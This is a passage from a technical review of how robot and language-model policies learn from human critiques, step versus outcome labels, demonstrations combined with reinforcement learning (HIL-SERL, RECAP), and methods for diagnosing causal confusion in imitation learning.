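Practice alone reached only −7 on one map and 12 on the other after 500 battles, so the critiques helped a lot. But adding practice to the critiques didn't help in the live study. Most people gave nearly twice as many labels to the version without practice, which responded almost immediately. The version with practice frustrated them because it made them wait three to seven minutes at a time and sometimes returned a worse policy that seemed to ignore their advice.

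Judah and colleagues then replayed the recorded critiques of four people with 100 battles of practice and nobody waiting.

| Person | Labels given | Critiques only | Critiques and practice | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 4, map 1 | 33 | 160 | 161 | −79 |
| User 3, map 1 | 115 | −96 | 93 | −79 |
| User 1, map 2 | 36 | 21 | 88 | −34 |
| User 2, map 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 | −34 |

In the replay, practice improved all four users' policies and rescued that of User 3, who gave the most labels but the least useful ones. User 4 achieved the best result with 33 labels. The replay measures how well the algorithm uses a given set of critiques, but not how practice affects the person, which may be why the live result was different.

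### Checking the answer or checking the working

A language model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Asked how long a train takes from 2:40 to 5:15, it might subtract the times as decimals to get 2.75, then subtract 0.40 because the train left at 40 minutes past. This gives 2 hours 35 minutes, which is correct by coincidence. For a departure at 2:50, the same method gives 2 hours 15 minutes, when the right answer is 2 hours 25 minutes. A label on the final answer would reward this reasoning in the first case, but a label on each step would not.

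*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared outcome labels with step labels. Outcome labels led to about as many correct final answers and took less labelling, but correct reasoning required step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained two versions of a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. One learned from a program's check of each training solution's final answer, and the other from people's checks of every step. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the verifier with step labels improved performance by about 8% over the one with outcome labels. The same report estimates that training it took about 0.001% of the computation used to pretrain the model, so the main expense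 was human work.

This comparison changed both what was labelled and the source of the labels, because people labelled the steps and a program labelled the outcomes. It also tested how well a verifier assesses finished solutions, rather than how well a policy learns when the labels serve as its reward.

In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. In 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a reasoning model directly on outcomes with an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, a program checks them, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 before any rescaling. Every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame.

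Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that a right-or-wrong judgement gives one bit of information per attempt. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. For a group of $N$ answers with success rate $p$, this happens with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. They derive the formula for answers the model has revised after feedback, but it holds for any group of independent attempts.

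| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a group of eight teaches nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |

Outcome labels are therefore most useful on questions that the model answers correctly some of the time. After pretraining there are many such questions, and a program can check the answers with almost no effort. For questions the model never gets right, Song and colleagues propose written feedback on what went wrong. People can supply the same kind of label as the program by marking answers right or wrong, but the success of automatic checking doesn't show that they could mark enough answers or mark them accurately enough.

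### When outcome labels are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under some conditions a learner needs only moderately more data with outcome labels than with step labels. They consider recorded attempts, each with its total reward. The learner looks for a reward function for single steps whose sums match the recorded totals, and then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. For a policy $\pi$, the resulting error in its estimated return is at most of order

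$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must contain the true one, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a fixed $C$, doubling the horizon can multiply the number of attempts needed by eight, but the growth isn't exponential.

The coefficient $C$ measures coverage as the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect the current state, and the recorded policy chose at random. For a new policy that always takes the same option at each step, $C$ is 2. The recorded policy produces any particular sequence of 20 choices in only about one in a million attempts. Earlier analyses of outcome labels often required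 coverage of complete attempts, so the result can improve on them exponentially.

Totals from different attempts can reveal errors that cancel within a single attempt, such as rating one step 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low. This is because attempts that reach the same state by different routes can continue in different ways. If the learner overrates only some of the routes, the totals will be wrong for some combinations of route and continuation, and the error will show up in the data. If it overrates every route by 0.3 and underrates every continuation by 0.3, the totals are always right and the error does no harm.

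This argument fails for a language model whose actions are tokens. Its state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states and actions then amounts to coverage of complete attempts. In the example with 20 steps, $C$ would rise from 2 to about a million. They suggest that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcome labels. Their theorem offers little support for this when a model generates text token by token.

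The learner in that theorem can't choose which attempts to make, but the one in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) can. The paper assumes coverability, which means that some single distribution over states and actions covers every policy the learner might try, with a small coefficient. Under this condition and suitable assumptions about the candidate functions, learning from outcome labels takes at most about $H$ times as many attempts as in the best comparable guarantee for step rewards.

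However, the learner must explore carefully. Suppose action A earns 0.20 and then 0.20, while action B earns 0.20 and then 0.19. A wrong reward function could predict 0 and then 0.38 for A, and 0 and then 0.39 for B, which is the right total for B. A learner that has only tried B can fit this function, rank B above A and never try A. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the reward function and the estimated returns together, preferring optimistic combinations that fit the data.

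Without coverability, outcome labels can be exponentially worse. In the example that Chen and colleagues construct, an attempt has two steps, and the learner has to find a hidden direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. If $x$ is the similarity between its guess and the hidden direction, the two rewards add up to

$$\underbrace{\tfrac13\big[\max(0,x-b)+x+1\big]}_{\text{first step}}+\underbrace{\tfrac13\big[1-x\big]}_{\text{second step}}=\tfrac23+\tfrac13\max(0,x-b).$$

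The second reward shows how close the guess is. In the total, $x$ cancels out unless it exceeds the threshold $b$, which happens only for the correct direction among the candidates. With $b = 2/3$, the average total is 0.67 for every wrong guess and 0.78 for the right one. A learner given only totals has to try the candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$, so there can be about 640 million in 100 dimensions. With step rewards, the number of attempts grows only as $d^2$.

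The two results don't conflict, because each guess in this example leads to a different state. No single distribution can cover hundreds of millions of such states well, so the coverage coefficient is enormous. The easy cases therefore differ from the hard one in coverage, not in whether the learner gathers its own data.

In both papers, a step reward is a share of the total reward. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the true step rewards are zero until the end, so knowing them adds nothing to the outcome label. When a person marks a line of working as wrong, that feedback is closer to the advantage that COACH assumes than to a step reward.

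Software can estimate a token's advantage from outcomes alone, by generating many continuations before and after it and comparing how often they are correct. If 60% of continuations are correct after "2 hours" but 5% are correct after "2 hours 75", the token "75" has an advantage of −0.55. Jia and colleagues prove that if the estimates are accurate, maximising the total of these advantages leads to the best policy, whichever policy wrote the continuations.

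Using the success rate after each step as the reward can favour the worse route. Suppose the success rate on one route is 0.5 after each of four steps, and on another it is 0.2 after each of the first three steps and 1 after the last. The rewards total 2.0 and 1.6, so the learner would choose the route that succeeds half the time over the one that always succeeds. Advantages count only the changes in success rate, so they favour the second route. Estimating these rates takes repeated attempts from the same point. A language model can continue from that point as often as necessary, but with a robot somebody would have to put the arm and the mug back in the same intermediate position before every attempt.

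## Combining demonstrations with outcome feedback

Outcome labels are of little use until a policy sometimes succeeds, and demonstrations can bring it to that point. The policy can then use the labels to learn which of its attempts to repeat, and may eventually perform better than the people who gave the demonstrations.

### Surpassing the teacher by selection

Suppose people demonstrating the mug task grasp the rim 70% of the time and the handle 30% of the time. Rim grasps succeed in half of all attempts and handle grasps in 90%. A policy that copies all these attempts, including the failures, succeeds 62% of the time, as its teachers do. It then practises, keeps only its successful attempts and trains on those. The share of handle grasps after $k$ rounds is

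$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9^k}{0.3 \times 0.9^k + 0.7 \times 0.5^k}.$$

| Rounds of practice | Handle grasps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 62% |
| 1 | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 89% | 86% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |

The policy can learn that the handle is better without being told, but selection only favours behaviour that the policy already tries. If a two-handed grasp would always work, but nobody demonstrated it and the policy never tries it by chance, the success rate stays at 90%.

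Reinforcement learning can also make the policy faster than its demonstrators, whereas behaviour cloning copies their pauses. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, a success after 100 actions is worth 0.37 and a success after 50 is worth 0.61, so finishing sooner increases the policy's return.

### Marking the poor parts of an attempt

In an early version of this combination, the teacher judged parts of an attempt instead of its outcome. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007), a teacher demonstrated how a simulated robot should intercept a ball, then watched the robot try and marked the parts it did poorly.

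The robot used a nearest-neighbour policy, which finds the stored example most similar to the current situation and repeats the action recorded there. The teacher's marks changed which example the robot used. With invented numbers, suppose two examples are at distances of 2 and 3 from the current situation. The robot copies the first, and the teacher marks the result as poor. If the mark doubles that example's distance to 4, the robot will copy the second one next time.

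The critiques improved both the robot's success rate and its efficiency. In a later paper, *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) report that the robot came to outperform its teacher on both. A policy can do this by dropping the teacher's worse choices and combining good ones from different demonstrations. But a policy that only repeats stored actions can't perform an action the teacher never showed.

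Advice operators remove this restriction. The teacher selects part of the robot's attempt and an operation, such as "turn more tightly", and a program calculates a new action for every recorded moment in that part. For example, it might increase the turning speed by 10% at each of 50 moments, which would be tedious for a person to do by hand. The corrected actions become new training data.

*Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008) tested this on a Segway robot that had to drive to a target position. Advice led to success and accuracy similar to or better than those from additional demonstrations. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012) found that feedback improved the policy more than extra demonstrations did, with less data. The two kinds of data also covered different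 situations and actions, probably because the feedback concerned situations the robot itself had reached, as in DAgger.

One of the researchers gave both the demonstrations and the feedback, so the result doesn't show how well other people would use the method. Someone also has to design the advice operators in advance. The 2009 paper tested binary critiques and advice operators on different tasks, so we can't tell from it which is better.

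### HIL-SERL

By 2024, researchers could train precise robot skills from camera images in a few hours by combining demonstrations, corrections and outcome labels. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call their system HIL-SERL. Training takes four steps:

1. A person steers the robot to produce about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which usually takes around five minutes. These train a classifier that decides from camera images whether the task is complete.
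2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, with a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.
4. The person watches and takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to reach a state it can't recover from. They intervene often at first and less as the policy improves.

The system keeps one store of data for demonstrations and another for the robot's own actions, and it adds corrections to both. Each update draws equally from the two stores, so the small amount of human data isn't outweighed by thousands of practice steps.

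HIL-SERL doesn't copy the human actions directly. It uses all the data to train a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, by minimising

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s',a')\big]\Big)^2 .$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the current policy would take there, and $\bar Q$ is an older copy of the function. Training then changes the policy to favour actions with a high $Q$.

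This spreads the value of a success backwards, one step at a time, to the states that led to it. The method is off-policy, so it can use actions from people and from earlier versions of the policy. Even a failed attempt can help if it passes through a state from which another attempt succeeded, because the learner can then credit the steps that led to that state.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections. They ran both methods for the same number of attempts and aimed for a similar number of interventions per attempt. The table shows six of the tasks, with 100 test attempts for each policy.

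| Task | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip a cable | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand over an object | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

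HIL-SERL needed 6 hours of training for the timing belt and 1 to 2.5 hours for the others. HG-DAgger averaged 54% success across the ten individual tasks with matched human data. The paper's average of 49.7% also includes two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, for which the baseline copied demonstrations without any corrections.

The comparison supports the claim that practice with a reward makes better use of the same demonstrations and corrections. However, HIL-SERL received slightly more human input, in the form of examples for its classifier. A perfect score in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of 97%. HIL-SERL did much worse on the ball and sandbag tasks in the OHP-RL experiments by Mo and colleagues.

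Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the human input on three tasks.

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, no human help | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning never succeeded without human help. With demonstrations alone, it mastered flipping but never assembled the dashboard, even with roughly ten times the usual number of demonstrations. The value of corrections therefore varies a lot between tasks. The researchers didn't test corrections without demonstrations, so the first 20 to 30 demonstrations might be unnecessary if someone corrects the robot.

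Luo and colleagues also tested three methods that keep the policy closer to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 75% on the memory card, from 0% to 18% on the dashboard and from 72% to 97% on flipping. Luo and colleagues argue that relying on a cloned policy hurts performance when cloning works badly. But these methods had no corrections, so it is fairer to compare them with HIL-SERL without corrections. In that comparison, one of the methods, IBRL, did better on the memory card, with 75% against 48%. It is therefore unclear from these results how closely a policy should follow its demonstrations.

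### RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task at a time. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, presents RECAP, which applies a similar combination to a vision-language-action model. This kind of robot policy is built on a pretrained vision-language model and takes images and an instruction as input and outputs movements.

The policy first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks, and then on demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task itself, sometimes with a person who takes over when needed. People judge whether each attempt succeeded. Each step receives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt receives a large extra penalty at the end.

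A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end. In an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The system can then estimate the advantage of an action from what happens over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{j=t}^{t+N-1} r_j + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$. Suppose $V$ predicts 400 remaining steps while the robot folds a shirt. If it predicts 330 after 50 more steps, the advantage is $-50 - 330 + 400 = 20$, because the robot has saved 20 steps. If it still predicts 400, the advantage is −50, because the robot has made no progress.

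The value function assigns credit within an attempt from a single label at the end. In one successful attempt at folding laundry, it gave a negative advantage to the moment when an arm crumpled the folded shirt. In a failed attempt to take a water filter out of a fridge, it did the same when the robot tipped the filter over.

RECAP then turns each advantage into a binary label, which is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The policy receives the label as text alongside the instruction and learns to predict the recorded action. It therefore learns what both good and bad actions look like. When the robot is deployed, the label is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that was paired with that label in training.

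The earlier mug example shows why this improves the policy. If 90% of handle grasps and 50% of rim grasps have positive labels, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{handle} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.44 .$$

This is the same share as after one round of keeping only successful attempts. But RECAP labels short stretches of movement, so it can also learn from the good parts of a failed attempt and avoid the bad parts of a successful one.

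Human corrections always receive a positive label, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task. They therefore consider corrections most useful for fixing large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts are important for learning from its successes and failures.

Physical Intelligence ran the tests itself, and human annotators judged each attempt against set criteria. The main baseline was the same pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

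| Task | Success after RECAP | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Over 90%, and already near the maximum before | About 50% higher after two rounds of practice |
| Fold varied laundry | Below the other tasks, but with about half as many failures as the baseline | More than doubled |
| Make espresso | Over 90%, with about half as many failures as the baseline | More than doubled |
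| Assemble boxes | About 90% for folding and for labelling, with more failures at stacking | Fell in the first round, then doubled in the second |

Much of the throughput gain in the espresso task must have come from speed. If the failure rate halved and ended below 10%, the baseline already succeeded around 80% of the time or more. Going from 80% to 90% would raise throughput by only about an eighth if each attempt took the same time.

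Amin and colleagues also report longer runs, including 13 hours of making espresso and over two hours of folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. These runs show that the robot can keep working, but they weren't compared with a baseline. The measured tests evaluated the robot in the same setting where it had practised, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to another kitchen or factory.

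### Which parts to imitate

RECAP is a form of selective imitation, in which the learner distinguishes between actions worth copying and actions to avoid. An older approach, advantage-weighted regression, gives each recorded action a weight of

$$\exp(A/\beta)$$

in the behaviour-cloning loss, where $\beta$ controls how selective the learner is. With $\beta = 10$, an action that saves 20 steps has a weight of 7.4 and one that wastes 50 has a weight of 0.007. The second action has almost no effect on the policy, so most of what it could teach is lost.

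In a test on T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same data. Both alternatives did worse than RECAP. Advantage-weighted regression achieved a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. PPO was stable only when the researchers allowed very small changes to the policy at each update.

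Selection can apply to human demonstrations too. In RECAP's pretraining, the value function labels demonstrated actions as positive or negative, so a clumsy or slow movement need not count as a good example just because a person made it. When the researchers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of a new task, however, they initially label every action as positive.

Selective imitation still needs attempts to select from. On the T-shirt task, training only on demonstrations and corrections gave worse results than also including the robot's autonomous attempts. Amin and colleagues found that the relative value of corrections and autonomous attempts depended on the task.

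### How much human input remains

Extra demonstrations may add little once the policy succeeds fairly often. In the flipping task, Luo and colleagues found that a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations succeeded 47% of the time and one cloned from 200 succeeded 46% of the time. Practice with outcome labels raised the success rate to 100%.

In principle, a single demonstration can be enough if the learner can start its attempts partway through it. Suppose a demonstration has 30 stages, and an untrained policy gets each one right one time in ten. If it always starts at the beginning, it needs about $10^{30}$ attempts to succeed once. If it starts just before the last stage, it needs about ten. Once it has learned that stage, it can start one stage earlier. Getting a first success from each of the 30 starting points takes about 300 attempts in total.

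This is easy in a simulator, which can restore any saved state, but a real arm would again need someone to set up each intermediate position. One demonstration also shows only one route from one starting point, so the policy has to learn through practice what to do if the mug is somewhere else.

The number of demonstrations can be a misleading measure of human effort. HIL-SERL needs only 20 to 30 demonstrations, but an operator also watches the robot for an hour or more. RECAP improved T-shirt folding without corrections in two rounds of 300 attempts each, but it started from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Each round of fine-tuning also took an average of about 200 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

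Practice can also take a long time. For box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with a person ready to take over. Two rounds come to 1,920 attempts, or 320 robot hours if each attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed. Several robots can share this time, but people still have to supervise attempts, label the results and reset the task, and this work replaces some of the work of demonstrating.

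### When the success label is wrong

Mistakes in the success labels do the most harm when real successes are rare. Suppose a classifier labels 5% of failures as successes and 5% of successes as failures. The table shows how many of the attempts it labels as successes actually succeeded.

| True success rate | Real successes among those labelled "success" |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
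| 50% | 95% |

If only 1% of a learner's attempts truly succeeded, a learner that copies the attempts labelled as successes would mostly copy mislabelled failures. Starting from demonstrations also helps with this problem, because it raises the success rate before the learner has to rely on the labels.

Random mistakes don't change which policy gets the highest average reward. With the same error rates, a policy with a true success rate of $p$ gets an average label of

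$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9p .$$

When outcome judgements contain random mistakes, a better policy still scores higher on average, although the learner may need more attempts to distinguish it from a worse one. Systematic mistakes are more serious. For example, if a tilted memory card looks fully inserted from the camera's angle, the policy can earn the full reward by tilting the card every time.

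Luo and colleagues collected extra examples when they found particular classifier mistakes, and they report that their classifiers generally achieved over 95% accuracy. But high accuracy can be misleading when most examples are failures. With 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a classifier that always answered "failure" would be right 83% of the time. HIL-SERL's classifier also checks the robot's state repeatedly during an attempt. If each of 100 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, almost 10% of failed attempts would receive a reward.

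An accurate label can also mislead the learner. If a person keeps taking over and finishing the task, the value of those successes spreads back to states from which the policy can't yet succeed on its own. Luo and colleagues warn that this makes the value function too optimistic and can destabilise training. They advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

What a policy learns from outcome feedback also depends on how success is defined. In one RECAP experiment, the baseline often failed to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up. Amin and colleagues made this a condition of success and ran two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts each. The new policy met the condition 97% of the time. A label that ignored the collar would not have favoured these folds over others.

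### Resets and safety

For HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues either programmed a movement to reset the scene between attempts or had the operator reset it. They also designed some tasks to make resetting easier. For example, they counted a memory card as inserted before its lock clicked shut, so the robot could pull it out again.

HIL-SERL starts the gripper in a different position on each attempt and describes its movements relative to that position. In the gripper's frame of reference, this resembles moving the target, which would normally be needed to vary the starting conditions. The trained policy could insert a memory card even while someone moved the motherboard.

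To prevent damage while the robot learns contact tasks by trial and error, HIL-SERL uses a controller that moves the arm as if a spring were pulling it towards a target. It also limits how far the policy can set the target from the arm's current position. For example, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 millimetres, the spring would pull with at most 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. A random action may then fail to insert the card, but is less likely to break it. After the robot assembled the motherboard, the computer started.

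This protection is less suitable for fast movements. In the Jenga and flipping tasks, the policy commanded forces directly, without feedback control of the resulting acceleration. Human corrections were also impractical in these tasks because the movements ended before a person could usefully intervene.

Demonstrations make exploration safer by starting the policy near behaviour that people have already tried. RECAP stays fairly close to this behaviour, since it explores only through the policy's own randomness and human takeovers. It may therefore miss a better method that looks very different. Amin and colleagues call its exploration relatively naive, and the system still depends on people for success labels, interventions and resets.

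## Diagnosing why a robot policy failed

An outcome label records that an attempt failed, and a value function like RECAP's can estimate when it started to go wrong. Neither shows why the policy failed, and the right fix depends on the cause. For example, the arm may have reached for the blue bowl instead of the mug because the two always stood together in training, or because both always stood at that end of the table.

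### Causal confusion

A policy can match its demonstrations by relying on a cue that accompanies the right action without being the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Two policies learn from the same recorded drives. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and learns to brake when the light is on. The other receives images of only the road, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well.

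Suppose each braking lasts two seconds and the camera records ten images a second. The brake light is on in 19 of the 20 images, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on matches the driver in 95% of them. It misses only the first image, where the driver reacts to the pedestrian. On the road, this policy never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

Testing the policy on further recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the light comes on with the brake in those too. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action on screen in the video game Pong, the cloned policy predicted unseen demonstrations better but scored lower in play. They also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game, in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against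 3.4). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action when its inputs reveal what that action was.

### Finding the misleading cue

With $n$ features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of features that the expert might be using. For 30 features, that is about a billion. Rather than train a policy for each set, de Haan and colleagues train one network on randomly masked features,

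$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G),$$

where $X$ is the list of features and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps some features and hides the rest. Changing $G$ gives a policy that relies on a different set. They then find the right set in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** The algorithm finds states where the masked policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there. If the light is on but the road is clear, a policy that follows the light brakes and one that watches the road doesn't, so one answer can separate them.
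- **Trial runs.** The algorithm runs policies with different masks and records the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates whether using each feature raises or lowers the reward.

On two simple simulated control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right features. Expert queries also worked, and needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which took hundreds of queries on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. DAgger queries the expert on the states the learner visits, whereas this method queries the expert only on states that distinguish between explanations.

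Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games, however. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. The method also needs a list of separate features, which camera images don't provide. Their experiments used computer-generated demonstrations with a misleading cue they had added. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both expert queries and rewards by varying the starting state of each attempt. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert.

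### Does the policy use its instructions?

The scene can mislead a robot that takes instructions. Operators often record one task many times in the same scene, so a cabinet in view almost always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a vision-language-action model with instructions and another from images alone.

| Simulated test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
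|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 household tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv | Near 0% | 55.2% |

The RoboCasa result shows that a policy can do almost as well on those 24 tasks without instructions as with them. With 50 attempts per task, part of the 3.2-percentage-point gap could be chance. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions.

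But the result doesn't show that the policy trained with instructions ignores them, because the other policy never had instructions and had to learn to manage without them. Testing whether a policy uses its instructions would require changing the instruction in the same scene and checking whether the behaviour changes. LIBERO Goal comes closer to this test because several of its tasks share the same arrangement of objects. The policy with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time there, so it must have used them.

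Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with a limit from information theory,

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The left side measures how much the action $a$ depends on the instruction $\ell$ once the image $v$ is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If every scene has only one instruction, the right side is zero, and the demonstrations contain no evidence that instructions matter. If two instructions are equally likely in each scene, the right side is one bit.

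Their training method rewards the policy for internal representations that predict the instruction better than the image alone does. It raised the success rate to 52.6% on RoboCasa and 66.5% on SimplerEnv. They also recommend recording more ambiguous scenes. For the arm, this could mean leaving the mug and the bowl in place and asking sometimes for one and sometimes for the other.

### Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation

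The methods so far look for the cue by experiment. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, combine an experiment with a question to the user. In their example, a factory has trained a robot to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. A customer with a glass mug tells it "get my mug", and it crashes. The method then has five steps:

1. The user watches the attempt and reports that it failed.
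2. The user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
3. Software edits the scene, for example by changing the mug's material or removing an object, and runs the policy on each version. It looks for the smallest change that makes the policy act as the user did. Here, the policy succeeds if the mug is ceramic.
4. The user sees the failed attempt next to the successful one, called a counterfactual demonstration, and says whether the mug's material should matter.
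5. If it shouldn't, the software copies the user's demonstration with other materials in place of glass, keeps the actions the same, and fine-tunes the policy on all the copies.

If the user thinks of the glass object as a cup rather than a mug, the material matters, and the software skips the fifth step.

The third step solves

$$\min_{\Delta\phi}\ \text{(number of concepts changed)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\mathrm{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t,$$

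where $\Delta\phi$ is the edit, $a_t^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the policy's action in the edited scene, $a_t^h$ is the user's action and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance.

The answer in the fourth step can greatly reduce the data needed. One test environment has 29 shapes and 81 colours. If only the colour of the object to pick up is irrelevant, one demonstration becomes 81 examples. Varying the shape and colour of both that object and its destination would give about 5.5 million examples, but some would be wrong if the user cares about one of those features.

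### What the user study measured

Peng and colleagues asked 20 people, two of whom had worked with machine learning, to name the concept that caused each policy failure. Participants saw either the failed attempt alone or the attempt and a counterfactual demonstration. They gave 240 responses on 12 tasks in three simulated environments, which involved moving to a coloured goal, unlocking a door to reach a goal, and placing objects with a robot arm.

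Counterfactual demonstrations made people significantly more accurate in all three environments, with the largest gain in the robot arm environment, which had the most concepts. The paper gives the accuracy rates only as a graph. In an earlier pilot with the robot arm, none of five people could pick out the relevant concepts better than chance without these demonstrations. Two listed too many because they weren't sure what might affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For example, they named the colour of a blue pan but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the destination could be anything other than a pan.

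People also had to recognise when a concept mattered to the task. If the task was to fetch the blue object, they correctly rejected a counterfactual with a red one 79% of the time. The remaining answers could do harm, because the software would then train the policy to ignore a feature that matters. The researchers assigned these goals, so the figure doesn't measure how well people report their own preferences.

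Peng and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which concept to vary when fine-tuning the policy: at random, with the accuracy of people who saw only the failure, with the accuracy of people who also saw a counterfactual, and always correctly. More accurate choices produced better policies from the same amount of data. The two human conditions were partly simulated, in that the software varied the right concept as often as people had named it and a random one otherwise.

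The evidence on user effort is weaker. A program supplied the demonstrations that users would give in practice, and the study didn't measure how long people took. No baseline used the user's time to collect extra demonstrations instead. The results support the claim that an accurate diagnosis makes better use of one demonstration, but they don't show how much time it saves.

### What people know and what has to be tested

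A person knows which features should matter, because that depends on what they want. They can't see which features the policy uses. For the mug task, the two questions combine as follows:

| | Should matter | Should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy uses it** | Position of the mug: no change needed | Position of the bowl: vary it in training |
| **The policy does not use it** | The word "mug" in the instruction: add scenes where it decides the right action | Colour of the wall: no change needed |

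A person can choose which form of feedback to give, but needs a test to establish why the policy failed. A plausible diagnosis can be wrong for several reasons.

Different causes can produce the same failure. Suppose the mug and the bowl always stood at the left end of the table in training. If only the mug is moved to the right, a policy that follows the bowl and one that always reaches left will both miss it. Moving the bowl to the middle shows which policy the robot has learned, because only the first will follow the bowl. Without this test, someone might blame the bowl and add copies of the demonstrations with bowls of other colours, which won't help if the policy always reaches left.

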